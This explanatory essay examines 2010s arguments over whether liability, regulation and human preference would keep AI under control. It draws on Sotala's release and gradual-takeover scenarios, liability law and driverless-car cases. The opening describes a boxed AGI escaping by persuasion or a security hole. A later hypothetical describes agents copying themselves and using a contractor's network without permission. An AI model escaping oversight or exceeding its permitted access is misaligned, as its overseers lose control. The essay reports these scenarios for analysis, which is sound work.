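# Objections of the 2010s that liability, institutions and the human wish for control would limit AI autonomy

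## What were these objections answering?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked how a machine could come to hold power over people. For years their usual answer was that it would escape human control. In this scenario, a laboratory builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. The laboratory keeps it "boxed", with no access to the outside world beyond a few guarded channels, but the AGI persuades someone to let it out or finds a hole in the security. Sceptics could reply that careful people would contain it more securely.

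During the 2010s, some writers on AI risk argued instead that the quality of the box matters much less, because owners would open it themselves, since an AI that acts alone is worth more to them than one that has to wait for permission. Critics objected that legal liability for damage would keep owners cautious, that employers and regulators would hold on to control, that people like to be in charge, and that AI could be just as useful without acting on its own.

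### An AI whose owners set it free

In 2016 Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts for the Foundational Research Institute, that any one of several separate routes could lead to an AI catastrophe, so anyone who wants to keep AI under control has to block them all. He was answering critics who said that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events, every one of which has to happen. He counted three routes by which an AI could gain the power to act on its own: it escapes, its owners release it, or it stays confined but ends up running things because people follow its advice.

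Two years later, Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* addressed the same question. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists five motives for voluntary release: economic benefit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical or philosophical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation, as when someone close to death sees the AI as their only chance of survival.

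Sotala gave most of his attention to the economic motive. Businesses have always automated what they could, partly to cut costs and partly because machines often do the job better, and management could be automated too. An AI running a company could think faster than human managers, handle more information, and work for a single purpose without office politics. To get these benefits, the owner would have to give the AI the freedom to make the decisions the work requires. Once some firms did this, their rivals would lose ground until they did it too. He expected this pressure to begin while AI systems were still "comfortably narrow", able to do one kind of thing, and to intensify as they became more general. If he was right, AI systems could gain autonomy gradually, without anyone ever facing a single decision about whether to release a dangerous one.

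An earlier post in the series adds a feedback effect. The tasks that resist automation longest are those that need flexibility, and they make up a growing share of the economy as machines take over everything else. That raises the reward for building more general AI and, Sotala wrote, for turning over control to it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) retells the sequence as a story about office life, which illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence for it. People let AI draft their emails, find it quick and good, and give it more jobs with less supervision. Companies then automate whole departments to keep up with competitors. Eventually business moves too fast for people to follow, which gives them another reason to step aside.

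*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for keeping AGI safe, including the "oracle", a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that an oracle would stay one for long, because its owners would gain so much by letting it act. They expected autonomous systems to take over any broad field that combined "high stakes, adversarial decision making and a need to act rapidly". Their best examples were high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, and automatic missile defence, where the human operator has seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Both examples are real, but they come from fields where speed decides the outcome. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended the conclusion to corporate management, where it seldom does. A board can usually take a week over a decision, so the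 case for giving its work to an AI has to rest on cost and the quality of the decisions, and trading algorithms are poor evidence for that.

### Autonomy, delegation and human sign-off

Much of the dispute depends on what an owner hands over to an AI system, so the terms need defining. *Autonomy* is how much an AI system decides and does without a human approving each step. *Delegation* is a person's or organisation's choice to let an AI system decide or act for them. *Human sign-off* is a rule or practice that a named person must approve a decision before it takes effect.

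A bank that lends to households might automate its decisions in stages. At first a loan officer reads each application, compares the applicant's income with their debts, and decides. The bank then buys a program that turns the application into a credit score, which the officer considers among the other papers before deciding. A later version recommends a decision and an interest rate, but the bank pays out no money until the officer signs. Up to this point a person must approve every loan, and the program has almost no autonomy. Then the bank lets the program approve small loans by itself, while the officer handles the large or odd ones and may reverse the rest within a few days. After that the program decides every application and pays out the money, and a manager checks the default rate once a quarter. Finally, the system also rewrites the lending criteria and chooses which towns to lend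 in, and the directors learn of these changes afterwards from the accounts.

At each of these steps the bank delegates more to the program, so the program's autonomy grows even if its capability does not. The objections of the 2010s concern autonomy, and most of them grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the AI will be good at the job.

Military planners describe the most contested step on this ladder as moving a human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A human in the loop has to give the order before a weapon fires, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. Sotala cited Wallach and Allen, who reported in 2012 that the US military wanted its operators of robot weapons to make this move. The loan officer makes the same move when she stops signing for small loans and starts reversing the bad ones.

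People can also keep signing off on decisions after they have stopped judging them. Suppose the officer has two hundred files a day, the program has hardly ever been wrong, and her superiors ask for reasons only when she disagrees with it. The bank has kept human sign-off, but in practice the program decides who gets a loan. Sotala describes this route, in which an AI stays contained but is in effect in control. His examples include Friedman and Kahn's worry in 1992 that doctors would come to act automatically on the recommendations of APACHE, a medical expert system, and that its "authority" would become hard to challenge. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observed in 2011 that bureaucrats often follow procedure to the letter because it protects them from blame, and obeying an AI would protect them even better. In Sotala's corporate version, an AI only advises a company, but its advice has never been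 wrong and nobody wants to risk a job by going against it. These conjectures are plausible, but no measurements support them. Still, they mean that anyone who relies on human sign-off as a safeguard has to show that the person signing still decides something.

### The objection in Sotala's own text

Sotala acknowledged the main difficulty for his argument. Giving an AI more power and autonomy "poses large risks for the company if the AI malfunctions", he wrote, and this would limit how far major, established companies went. He did not expect the limit to hold everywhere, because start-ups would see an opening and trading firms already trusted software with enormous sums. One such firm, Knight Capital, lost $440 million to a glitch in 2012.

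A malfunction can cost a company money in two ways, which the concession does not distinguish. If the bank's program lends to people who cannot repay, the bank loses its own money, so it has reason to be careful even without a law. If the program wrongly turns down thousands of sound applicants, they bear the loss, and the bank shares it only if someone can make it pay. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused or is responsible for, and it turns other people's losses into a cost for the program's owner. How much the risk of malfunction discourages delegation therefore depends a good deal on the law.

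The same holds for regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported it in general, called an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, and noted that people were already calling for rules on high-frequency trading. But they also wrote that legislation tends to lag behind technology, that rules for AI applications would probably not reach basic research, and that lobbying made the result uncertain. Their survey proposes regulation as something people ought to bring about against considerable resistance, whereas the objectors of the 2010s tended to predict that institutions would impose control, as they do with any dangerous product. Somebody can support regulation and still doubt that prediction. A comment that appears to be Sotala's takes roughly that position in the discussion of the chapter summary on LessWrong, a forum where many writers on AI risk post. The commenter allows that regulation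 might deal with corporations that run their daily business on early AGI, but warns that the rules would need to get many details right to be effective.

How much restraint it would take to defeat the release argument depends on the danger in question. If the danger is a single powerful AI in careless hands, nearly everyone has to show restraint. As Sotala pointed out, one group's caution is of limited benefit if another group later builds an AI and intentionally sets it free, so a deterrent that works on nine laboratories out of ten fails. Liability is weakest against the rarer motives on his list, because neither a terrorist nor a dying man worries much about a lawsuit. The objections are strongest against his "gradual takeover" scenario, which doesn't need such people. In it, many corporations, governments and individuals hand functions over to AI systems until society depends on them,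 and the systems, after repeated upgrades, end up making all the decisions. This requires delegation on a very large scale by the institutions with the most to lose in court, so a deterrent that held back most of them would make the scenario much less plausible, even if a few start-ups ignored it.

### Three ways to disagree

Some critics denied that people would hand over final control to AI. They argued that liability, regulation and the wish for control would stop a bank, for example, from delegating much beyond the point where an officer signs off on the AI's decisions. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker defended a version of this view in 2018, ridiculing the idea that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

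Others accepted that people would delegate and argued that owners could keep the delegated power within bounds. For example, a bank could let a program make loans but cap the amounts, audit a sample, and threaten to switch to a competitor's product. The economist Robin Hanson took this position in 2019 in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Economists study such arrangements as relations between a *principal*, who wants a task done, and an *agent*, who does it and may have other aims or better information. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) applies this principal-agent theory, along with the common law of agency, to commercial AI systems that already carry out complex tasks with "only limited human involvement". An older, similar idea was to write the bounds into law. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the roboticist Hans Moravec recommended laws requiring any AGI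 to have programming that made it safe and subservient.

Others held that the world could have the benefits of AI without this kind of delegation. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in 2019 that general AI capability could come from a large collection of *AI services*, systems that each perform a bounded task on request and have no goals beyond it. In the lending example, the bank buys one service that scores applications, another that looks for fraud and a third that drafts the letters, and no system has the aim of running a loan business. Holden Karnofsky had proposed a forerunner in 2012, "tool AI", which would compute what people asked of it and leave the decisions to them. Everyday software already works in a similar way, which *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* calls the "tool paradigm". People use a program for specific tasks, through an interface designed for the purpose, as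 they use a search engine. The paper adds that there are compelling arguments that AI systems with flexible, general abilities will not fit this paradigm. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made a simpler argument against the question-answering oracle, that its owner could turn it into a free-acting system with relatively little effort and would often have reason to.

Evidence against one of these positions may not count against another. If banks everywhere stopped requiring a loan officer's signature, that would be strong evidence against the claim that people will not delegate, but hardly any evidence against the claim that they can control what they have delegated. The positions also fit together poorly, since anyone who expects owners to keep every important decision for themselves has little use for a theory of how to supervise an AI that makes those decisions.

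That is partly because the critics wrote separately, for different readers and often against different opponents. Pinker was defending the record of human progress in a book for the general public that treated AI as one alarm among many. Hanson had spent years arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom", the fear that an obscure and feeble AI might improve itself without warning and take over the world within a weekend. After some people complained to him privately that he had ignored slower scenarios, he turned to them in *An Outside View of AI Control*, also on Overcoming Bias. His 2019 post answered one such scenario, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Drexler was proposing a model of how AI development would proceed.

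## How would legal liability keep humans in charge?

Critics who relied on liability expected firms to keep humans in charge because they might have to pay for harm an AI system did. Most legal writing on such liability in the 2010s was about driverless cars. Its authors were not answering Sotala or anyone else who worried about AI gaining power, but they worked out in far more detail than the critics when a machine's owner or maker would have to pay.

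### When a firm has to pay

Under *negligence*, people who cause harm must pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian owes her nothing if a careful driver would have hit her too. Marchant and Lindor write in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012) that courts usually judge care by standard industry practice, or by comparing the cost of a precaution with its benefit.

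Under *strict liability*, whoever caused the harm has to pay even if no one was careless. American law nominally applies this rule to the makers of products, but a victim still has to show that the product was defective. If a car leaves the factory with a cracked axle, the maker pays however careful the factory was. If the complaint is about the design, which every car of that model shares, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Marchant and Lindor point out that courts have added this kind of reasonableness test to strict liability, which brings it close to negligence in practice. They expected disputes over autonomous vehicles to be mostly about design, since factories can copy software and navigation systems with few errors.

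An employer is liable for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them, but normally only if the employee was at fault, for example by acting carelessly. This liability is tied to control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the standard American summary of agency law, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's right of control". An AI system is not an employee, and a court cannot make it pay because it owns nothing. Someone else has to answer for it, as Air Canada did when its customer-service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer.

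### What a reviewer is worth to the firm

An example with invented numbers illustrates the deterrence argument. A firm uses an AI system to make 1,000,000 decisions a year. One decision in 10,000 goes wrong and does $100,000 of harm to someone outside the firm, so 100 bad decisions do $10m of harm a year. If the firm required human sign-off, reviewers would cost $2 a decision, or $2m a year, and would catch half of the bad decisions, leaving $5m of harm.

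| Invented case | Firm's yearly cost without reviewers | Firm's yearly cost with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all the harm | $10m | $7m |
| The firm pays for a third of the harm | $3.33m | $3.67m |
| The firm pays for all the harm, but the system errs ten times less often | $1m | $2.5m |

A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes saves $3m by keeping the reviewers, so nobody needs to order it to keep them. According to the deterrence argument, any firm that must pay for harm will likewise keep a human wherever the harm prevented would cost it more than employing that person.

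Firms seldom pay for all the harm they do. Some victims never find out that a machine's decision hurt them, and others cannot prove it or cannot afford to try. The reviewers cost $2 a decision and prevent $5 of harm on average, so the firm has a reason to keep them only if it expects to pay for at least 40% of the harm it does. If it pays for only a third, dismissing them saves it about $330,000 a year, while people outside the firm suffer another $5m of harm.

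The firm also drops its human reviewers if the system becomes accurate enough. With one error in 100,000 decisions, the reviewers cost $2m and prevent $500,000 of harm, so even a firm liable for all the damage saves money by dropping them. Under full liability, reviewers stop being worth their cost once the system errs less than once in 25,000 decisions. A negligence rule would not bring them back, because a court that compared the cost of review with the harm it prevented would not find the firm careless for dropping it.

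This weakens the case that liability would keep humans in charge permanently, since Sotala's argument was about systems that keep improving. The critics' best answer is probably that better systems will be given bigger jobs. If errors become ten times rarer but each does ten times the damage, the expected harm is back at $10m and the reviewers are worth having again, provided they can still recognise half of the errors. But if the delay caused by review cost the firm another $4 a decision, keeping the reviewers would cost it $11m in all, against $10m without them. The firm would then drop them even under full liability and with the original error rate.

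Liability also gives the firm a reason to look for precautions that are cheaper than human supervision. Desai and Riedl rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use a fixed set of another program's functions. They discuss the fear that an AI agent might order a thousand pizzas by mistake. A restaurant could prevent that if its API rejected very large orders, without anyone having to read them. A firm that wants to avoid paying damages may therefore restrict what its AI system can do and still let it act alone within those restrictions.

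### The makers of driverless cars

The hypothetical firm pays on the same terms whether a reviewer approved a decision or the system made it alone. Marchant and Lindor argued that carmakers, by contrast, would face more liability without a human driver. They cited a federal survey of 5,471 crashes in which the driver was the primary cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of only 130. Carmakers can usually leave the cost of a crash to the driver who caused it, but if there is no driver, the maker is the most likely defendant in most of the crashes that remain. If autonomous cars had prevented nine in ten of the crashes in the survey, about 547 would still have happened. If the makers had to answer for all of them, they would face about four times as many claims as before, even though the roads would be much safer.

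Marchant and Lindor doubted that a maker of driverless cars could defend itself by showing that its car was safer than a human driver. They argued that a court would instead compare the car that crashed with a slightly different version of the same car. With hindsight, an expert witness can nearly always describe a small change that would have avoided the crash, and its cost will look small compared with a death. So a maker whose cars were safer than human drivers overall could still lose case after case. They also feared how jurors would react, because people often respond with special anger when a safety innovation does harm, an effect known as "betrayal aversion". They cited a jury that awarded over $100m in punitive damages against General Motors because of where it had put the fuel tank on a pickup truck, although they said the truck was at least as crashworthy overall as most vehicles.

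If Marchant and Lindor were right, liability could keep a human at the wheel even where he causes more harm than he prevents. Makers would have a stronger reason not to remove the driver than in the invented example, but more people would die. A maker might also want a driver there to take the blame, because a court may hold him partly or wholly responsible if he has an override and negligently fails to use it. Marchant and Lindor mention a 1949 judgment about a plane on autopilot that collided with another, in which the judge blamed the pilot because his duty "to keep a proper and constant lookout is unavoidable". A person kept in the seat mainly to take the blame may have neither the time nor the information to decide anything.

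They saw the deterrent as a problem and looked for ways to weaken it, such as laws limiting makers' liability, though they conceded that a protected maker has less reason to keep improving its cars. Marchant still held this view eight years later in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020), which called makers' concerns about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment and concluded that they were justified.

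### Accidents that nobody can explain

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) thought existing law could deal with most accidents. As long as a court can trace a machine's error to the people who designed, built or programmed it, the machine is a tool and ordinary product liability applies. He expected courts to hold machines to a higher standard than people. In a 1957 Louisiana case, the court excused a driver who had hit a woman hurrying into the road, because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a moment to react. The maker of a driverless car could not use that excuse, and Vladeck thought a court would compare the car with other driverless cars.

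Vladeck found it harder to say what should happen when a machine does something that its makers did not intend and that no defect explains. In his example, engineers have programmed a car to avoid hitting people at all costs, even if it has to steer into a wall. A woman runs into the road, and the car brakes gently and hits her. Every part worked, and a jury might even find the outcome sensible, since hitting the wall could have hurt the passengers. An employer is not liable for an employee who goes off on business of his own. Vladeck argued that a machine that can set its own priorities may similarly cease to be anyone's agent, which leaves the victim with nobody to sue.

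He proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for these rare cases. He argued that the victim has done nothing to deserve the loss, while the makers can spread it over all their customers through higher prices. The rule would also avoid the expense of searching for a cause that nobody can find, and he thought a predictable rule would encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one.

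Vladeck's rule was meant to compensate victims and would do little to keep a human in charge. If nobody can explain an accident, paying for it does not show the maker which precaution it should have taken. The rule only makes autonomous machines a bit more expensive, and Vladeck noted that insurance might cost very little if driverless cars crashed as rarely as some experts forecast. He suggested that all the companies that built the car and its parts could share the cost of an accident. Alternatively, the law could make the car a legal "person" that must carry insurance, perhaps with a switch that disables it when the policy lapses. Victims would then sue the car and collect from its insurance, and neither its maker nor its owner would have to defend what it did.

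### When the machine is safer than the person

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Abbott objected that the law judges machines and people by different rules. A person who causes an accident, and in effect their employer, owes damages only for carelessness. The supplier of an equivalent machine is probably strictly liable, Abbott argued, which discourages automation that would make people safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's staff cause $12m of harm a year, half of it through carelessness, and that a machine would cause $8m. The firm pays $6m in damages for its staff. The machine's supplier would pay $8m and add that to the price. If everything else costs the same, the firm keeps its staff, although the machine would cause $4m less harm.

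Abbott proposed that a supplier who can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence. The court would judge what the machine did, as it would with a human, rather than how engineers had designed it. *Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis, similarly argues that accidents caused by robots belong under fault-based rules rather than product liability, because a robot replaces a person's decisions.

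The size of the problem depends on how strict product liability is, and legal writers disagreed about this. Marchant and Lindor thought that courts had already weakened the rule until it resembled negligence, and that the danger to makers came from hindsight and angry juries. Like them, Vladeck noted that courts have generally treated software as a service rather than a product, so it is less clear that strict liability would apply to a program that approves loans. If they are right, Abbott's change of rule would help suppliers less than he hoped, because juries can also judge negligence with hindsight.

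Abbott also argued that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge people against the computer instead of a reasonable person. A human driver would then be negligent if he caused a crash that a computer would have avoided. His proposal would change the law, but it extends the ordinary logic of negligence, under which a firm is careless if it ignores a cheap way to prevent harm. If courts adopted it, a firm that insisted on human decisions could owe damages for doing so. Liability would then encourage firms to hand decisions over to computers, contrary to what the critics of the 2010s expected.

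### Firms with little to lose

Liability deters less when the defendant cannot pay. Economists call a person or firm *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) applies the idea to AI and cites a model by Shavell, an economist who studies accident law. In the model, someone spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. People who would have to pay for all the harm choose x to minimise x + p(x)h, so they spend on care until one more dollar reduces the expected harm by one dollar. People whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so they minimise x + p(x)y and spend less on care. The fewer assets they have, the less they spend.

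Suppose the invented firm no longer causes a hundred separate harms a year but runs a 1-in-100 risk each year of a single disaster that does $1bn of harm. The expected harm is still $10m a year, so reviewers who halve the risk for $2m a year still save society an expected $5m. A company with $1bn in assets would keep them. A company with $100m in assets can lose only $100m, so the risk costs it an expected $1m a year. The reviewers would save it $500,000 of that, which is less than their pay. It would need more than $400m in assets to have a financial reason to keep them.

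This gap is much more serious for AI risk than for car crashes. The catastrophes that worried Sotala would do more harm than any company could pay for, and the worst of them might leave nobody to sue. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* concludes that liability might fail to deter if AI evolves in ways its designers did not intend, and it recommends safety regulation that applies before any harm occurs. Insurance would help pay victims, but it may encourage carelessness if the insurer cannot see how much care a firm takes.

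The judgment-proof problem helps to explain why Sotala expected start-ups to take risks that established firms would avoid, since a company with almost no assets has almost nothing to lose in court. His example of Knight Capital was a poor fit, because the firm had a great deal to lose. The $440m that its trading software lost was its own money, so no court had to make it pay. It had strong financial reasons to be careful and still let the software trade, which is some evidence against the view that the prospect of a large loss is enough to keep humans in control. This is also what one would expect of a business that depends on speed, because it would lose most of its trades if a person had to approve each order.

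### Companies that an AI runs

An owner can also arrange to have little to lose. Sotala drew on the legal scholars Bayern and LoPucki, who had argued that an AI could control a company under existing law. In Bayern's 2015 version, a person registers an American limited liability company, signs an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraws. The company remains a legal person, but no human supervises it. Some countries forbid companies without owners, but LoPucki argued in 2017 that people can largely get around such rules by setting up companies that own one another.

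Sotala imagined a start-up that creates several AI systems, gives each of them a company and some starting money, and lets them compete, with the founders risking only that money. This plan is hard to combine with Bayern's method, because founders who have really withdrawn would seem to have no claim on the profits, while those who keep a claim are still owners. But the plan does not need ownerless companies. The owners of an ordinary limited company already risk only what they put in, so they could fund an AI-run subsidiary on the same terms as any other risky venture.

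Others doubt that existing company law can accommodate AI managers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, write that traditional corporate governance will not work for AIs because it relies on identifying the individual humans who may act for the company. They also note that Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be natural persons. That requirement does not affect Bayern's example, an LLC, which its members can run under an operating agreement without a board. A determined corporation could also get around it by having a human director sign whatever an AI recommends. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* advises lawmakers to leave AI within existing legal categories rather than create an electronic legal personality for it.

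Arbel and colleagues are more concerned about whether a victim could find the right defendant. In a story they set in 2030, a man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other companies, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. If such cases became common, firms would pay for a smaller share of the harm their systems do. In the earlier invented example, the reviewers lose their jobs once that share falls below 40%.

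To solve this, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Every action taken in the company's name would have to carry a digital certificate, so that a victim could trace it to the company and its owners. The company would hold its own money and could lose it in court. They expect that AIs with goals would take precautions to avoid losing money they need. The human owners could be liable where they could reasonably have averted the harm. The threat of damages would then apply mainly to the AIs running the company, and would no longer be a reason to put a human in charge instead.

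## Did liability hold back autonomous systems in practice?

Driverless cars are a natural test of the deterrence argument. If carmakers were as worried about lawsuits as Marchant and Lindor expected in 2012, they should have kept a driver responsible for as long as they could, but in 2015 some companies seemed to do the opposite.

### Volvo's promise

In October 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, the chief executive of Volvo Cars, announced that his company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes?* reported that Google and Mercedes-Benz made similar statements within days. All three companies were offering to accept the liability that was supposed to deter them.

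Volvo promised to pay only for crashes that its self-driving technology caused, according to Autoblog's *Can't accept autonomous liability?* (2015). The promise excluded crashes under human control and those the car could not avoid because someone else drove recklessly. Harris, in *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*, argued that every maker of autonomous vehicles would be held responsible for its mistakes anyway. If so, Volvo had promised roughly what a court would have required.

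Volvo also had its own reasons for promising early to accept liability. Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving* presents the promise as part of an appeal for one set of federal rules, because Samuelsson thought no company could run credible tests under fifty different state laws. Peter Mertens, who ran Volvo's research and development, added that a maker that refused liability was clearly not confident in its technology, as AM Online's *Volvo will accept liability for vehicles in autonomous mode* (2015) reported. He had a point, since buyers can learn something from a promise that costs most to the maker whose cars crash most. But the promise costs nothing until the cars are on the road, and in 2015 nobody could buy one.

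Other carmakers were more cautious. Korosec (2015), in *We will accept all liability when our cars are in autonomous mode*, found that Audi thought it too early to take a position and that Ford would not reveal its position. A spokesman for General Motors said that drivers of its existing cars were still in control and "still ultimately responsible". Volvo, meanwhile, planned to provide 100 Gothenburg customers with cars that would drive themselves on about 50 kilometres of selected roads, starting in 2017.

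Volvo sold its EX90 and ES90 models with a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, on the roof, but never delivered the software meant to use it. By July 2026 it was paying compensation, and Norwegian owners received 18,000 kroner (about $1,900) each, according to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026). Volvo had ended its contract with the lidar supplier, Luminar, in November 2025, citing supply risk and Luminar's failure to meet its obligations, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection a month later. None of this had to do with who pays for a crash. A carmaker willing to accept liability can still fail to deliver for ordinary industrial reasons, so slow progress towards autonomy is not in itself evidence that liability is the cause.

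### Cars that leave the driver responsible

Better evidence comes from carmakers that have sold such a system. At Level 2 of driving automation, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to keep watching the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, while the system is on, the driver may look away and the manufacturer is liable. S&P Global (2026) reports that some early supporters of Level 3 are retreating from it. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. The industry is instead promoting "Level 2+", which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road.

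S&P Global says rules for the two levels have diverged because of liability, as the deterrence argument predicts. It also names high costs, weak demand and slow regulators. BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, and Stellantis cited cost, the difficulty of validation and limited customer interest.

These explanations partly overlap. A maker that has to pay for crashes will let its system run only in conditions where it trusts the system, and S&P Global connects the speed caps and narrow operating conditions of the German systems with the makers' liability. Until recently, such a system worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. It cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched itself off. The speed cap limited it to traffic jams, and few drivers will pay that much for help in traffic jams.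 Liability can therefore make a product too limited to sell, even if nobody sues.

Immature technology would produce the same pattern, however. If the systems were not yet safe enough to run unwatched at higher speeds, liability stopped makers from removing the human too early, as the critics of the 2010s said it would. If they were safe enough, liability kept a human in place and lives were lost as a result, as Marchant and Lindor feared. The sales record is consistent with both explanations. Regulation was also an obstacle. United Nations rules now allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to write them into its own law, and only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so.

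The driver-supervised systems that are replacing Level 3 do more of the driving. BMW's version works hands-free on motorways at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, and recognises traffic lights in towns. Liability seems to have slowed systems that let the driver stop paying attention, while makers automated more of the driving but kept the driver responsible for it. S&P Global forecasts that Level 2+ will grow much faster than Level 3 up to 2030, although it expects better computing and cheaper sensors to make later Level 3 systems more viable. Driverless taxis differ because their operators have no driver to hold responsible.

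### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which at 45 miles an hour is more than 100 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

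Uber's design relied on the human, not the system, to brake hard in an emergency. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had disabled the automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

A county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and advised the police to investigate the driver, Vasquez, further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.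 The NTSB concluded that her distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the position that Vasquez was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish first posted the paper in April 2016, almost two years before Herzberg's death. A newspaper column on the blog Memex connected the idea to the crash, comparing the Uber driver with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane.

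The comparison fits Vasquez only in part. Memex describes the crumple zone as a case of blaming someone who had limited control, but Vasquez had a working brake, and the prosecutor told the judge that her one job was to watch the road. However, Uber had given her a job that people predictably fail at. It relied on her alone for emergency braking, on a test loop she was driving for the second time that evening, and did little to keep her alert.

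After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, Arizona's governor barred it from further tests, and other companies slowed their plans for driverless taxis. Uber eventually sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora. The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* reported that the division was burning roughly $500m a year and would soon have run out of money. Criminal liability fell on Uber's employee and did little to restrain the company. The political and public reaction to the crash did far more to slow the industry, and it stopped Uber's tests years before any court passed sentence.

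Drivers who own their cars can also face criminal charges. In December 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR described the case as probably the first felony case of its kind.

### The verdict against Tesla

A Miami jury divided the blame differently in August 2025, holding Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's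 *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury awarded $19.5m to the estate of Benavides Leon, $23.1m to Angulo and $200m in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026.

Tesla has appealed, with powerful support. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to a duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want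 the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the jury's figures, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200m to about $128m. The appeal was still pending in summer 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* recorded the latest filings.

If the verdict stands, it weakens the protection that a human driver gives the maker. This could make carmakers more careful, but it also means they have less to gain by keeping the driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker's driver-supervised cars do $90m of harm a year. If drivers take all the blame, the maker pays nothing, and removing the driver would add to its costs even if its driverless cars crashed far less often. But if juries regularly made the maker pay a third, it would owe $30m a year with drivers in place. A driverless version would then reduce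 its liability costs if it did less than $30m of harm, a cut of more than two-thirds, even though the maker had to pay for all of that harm.

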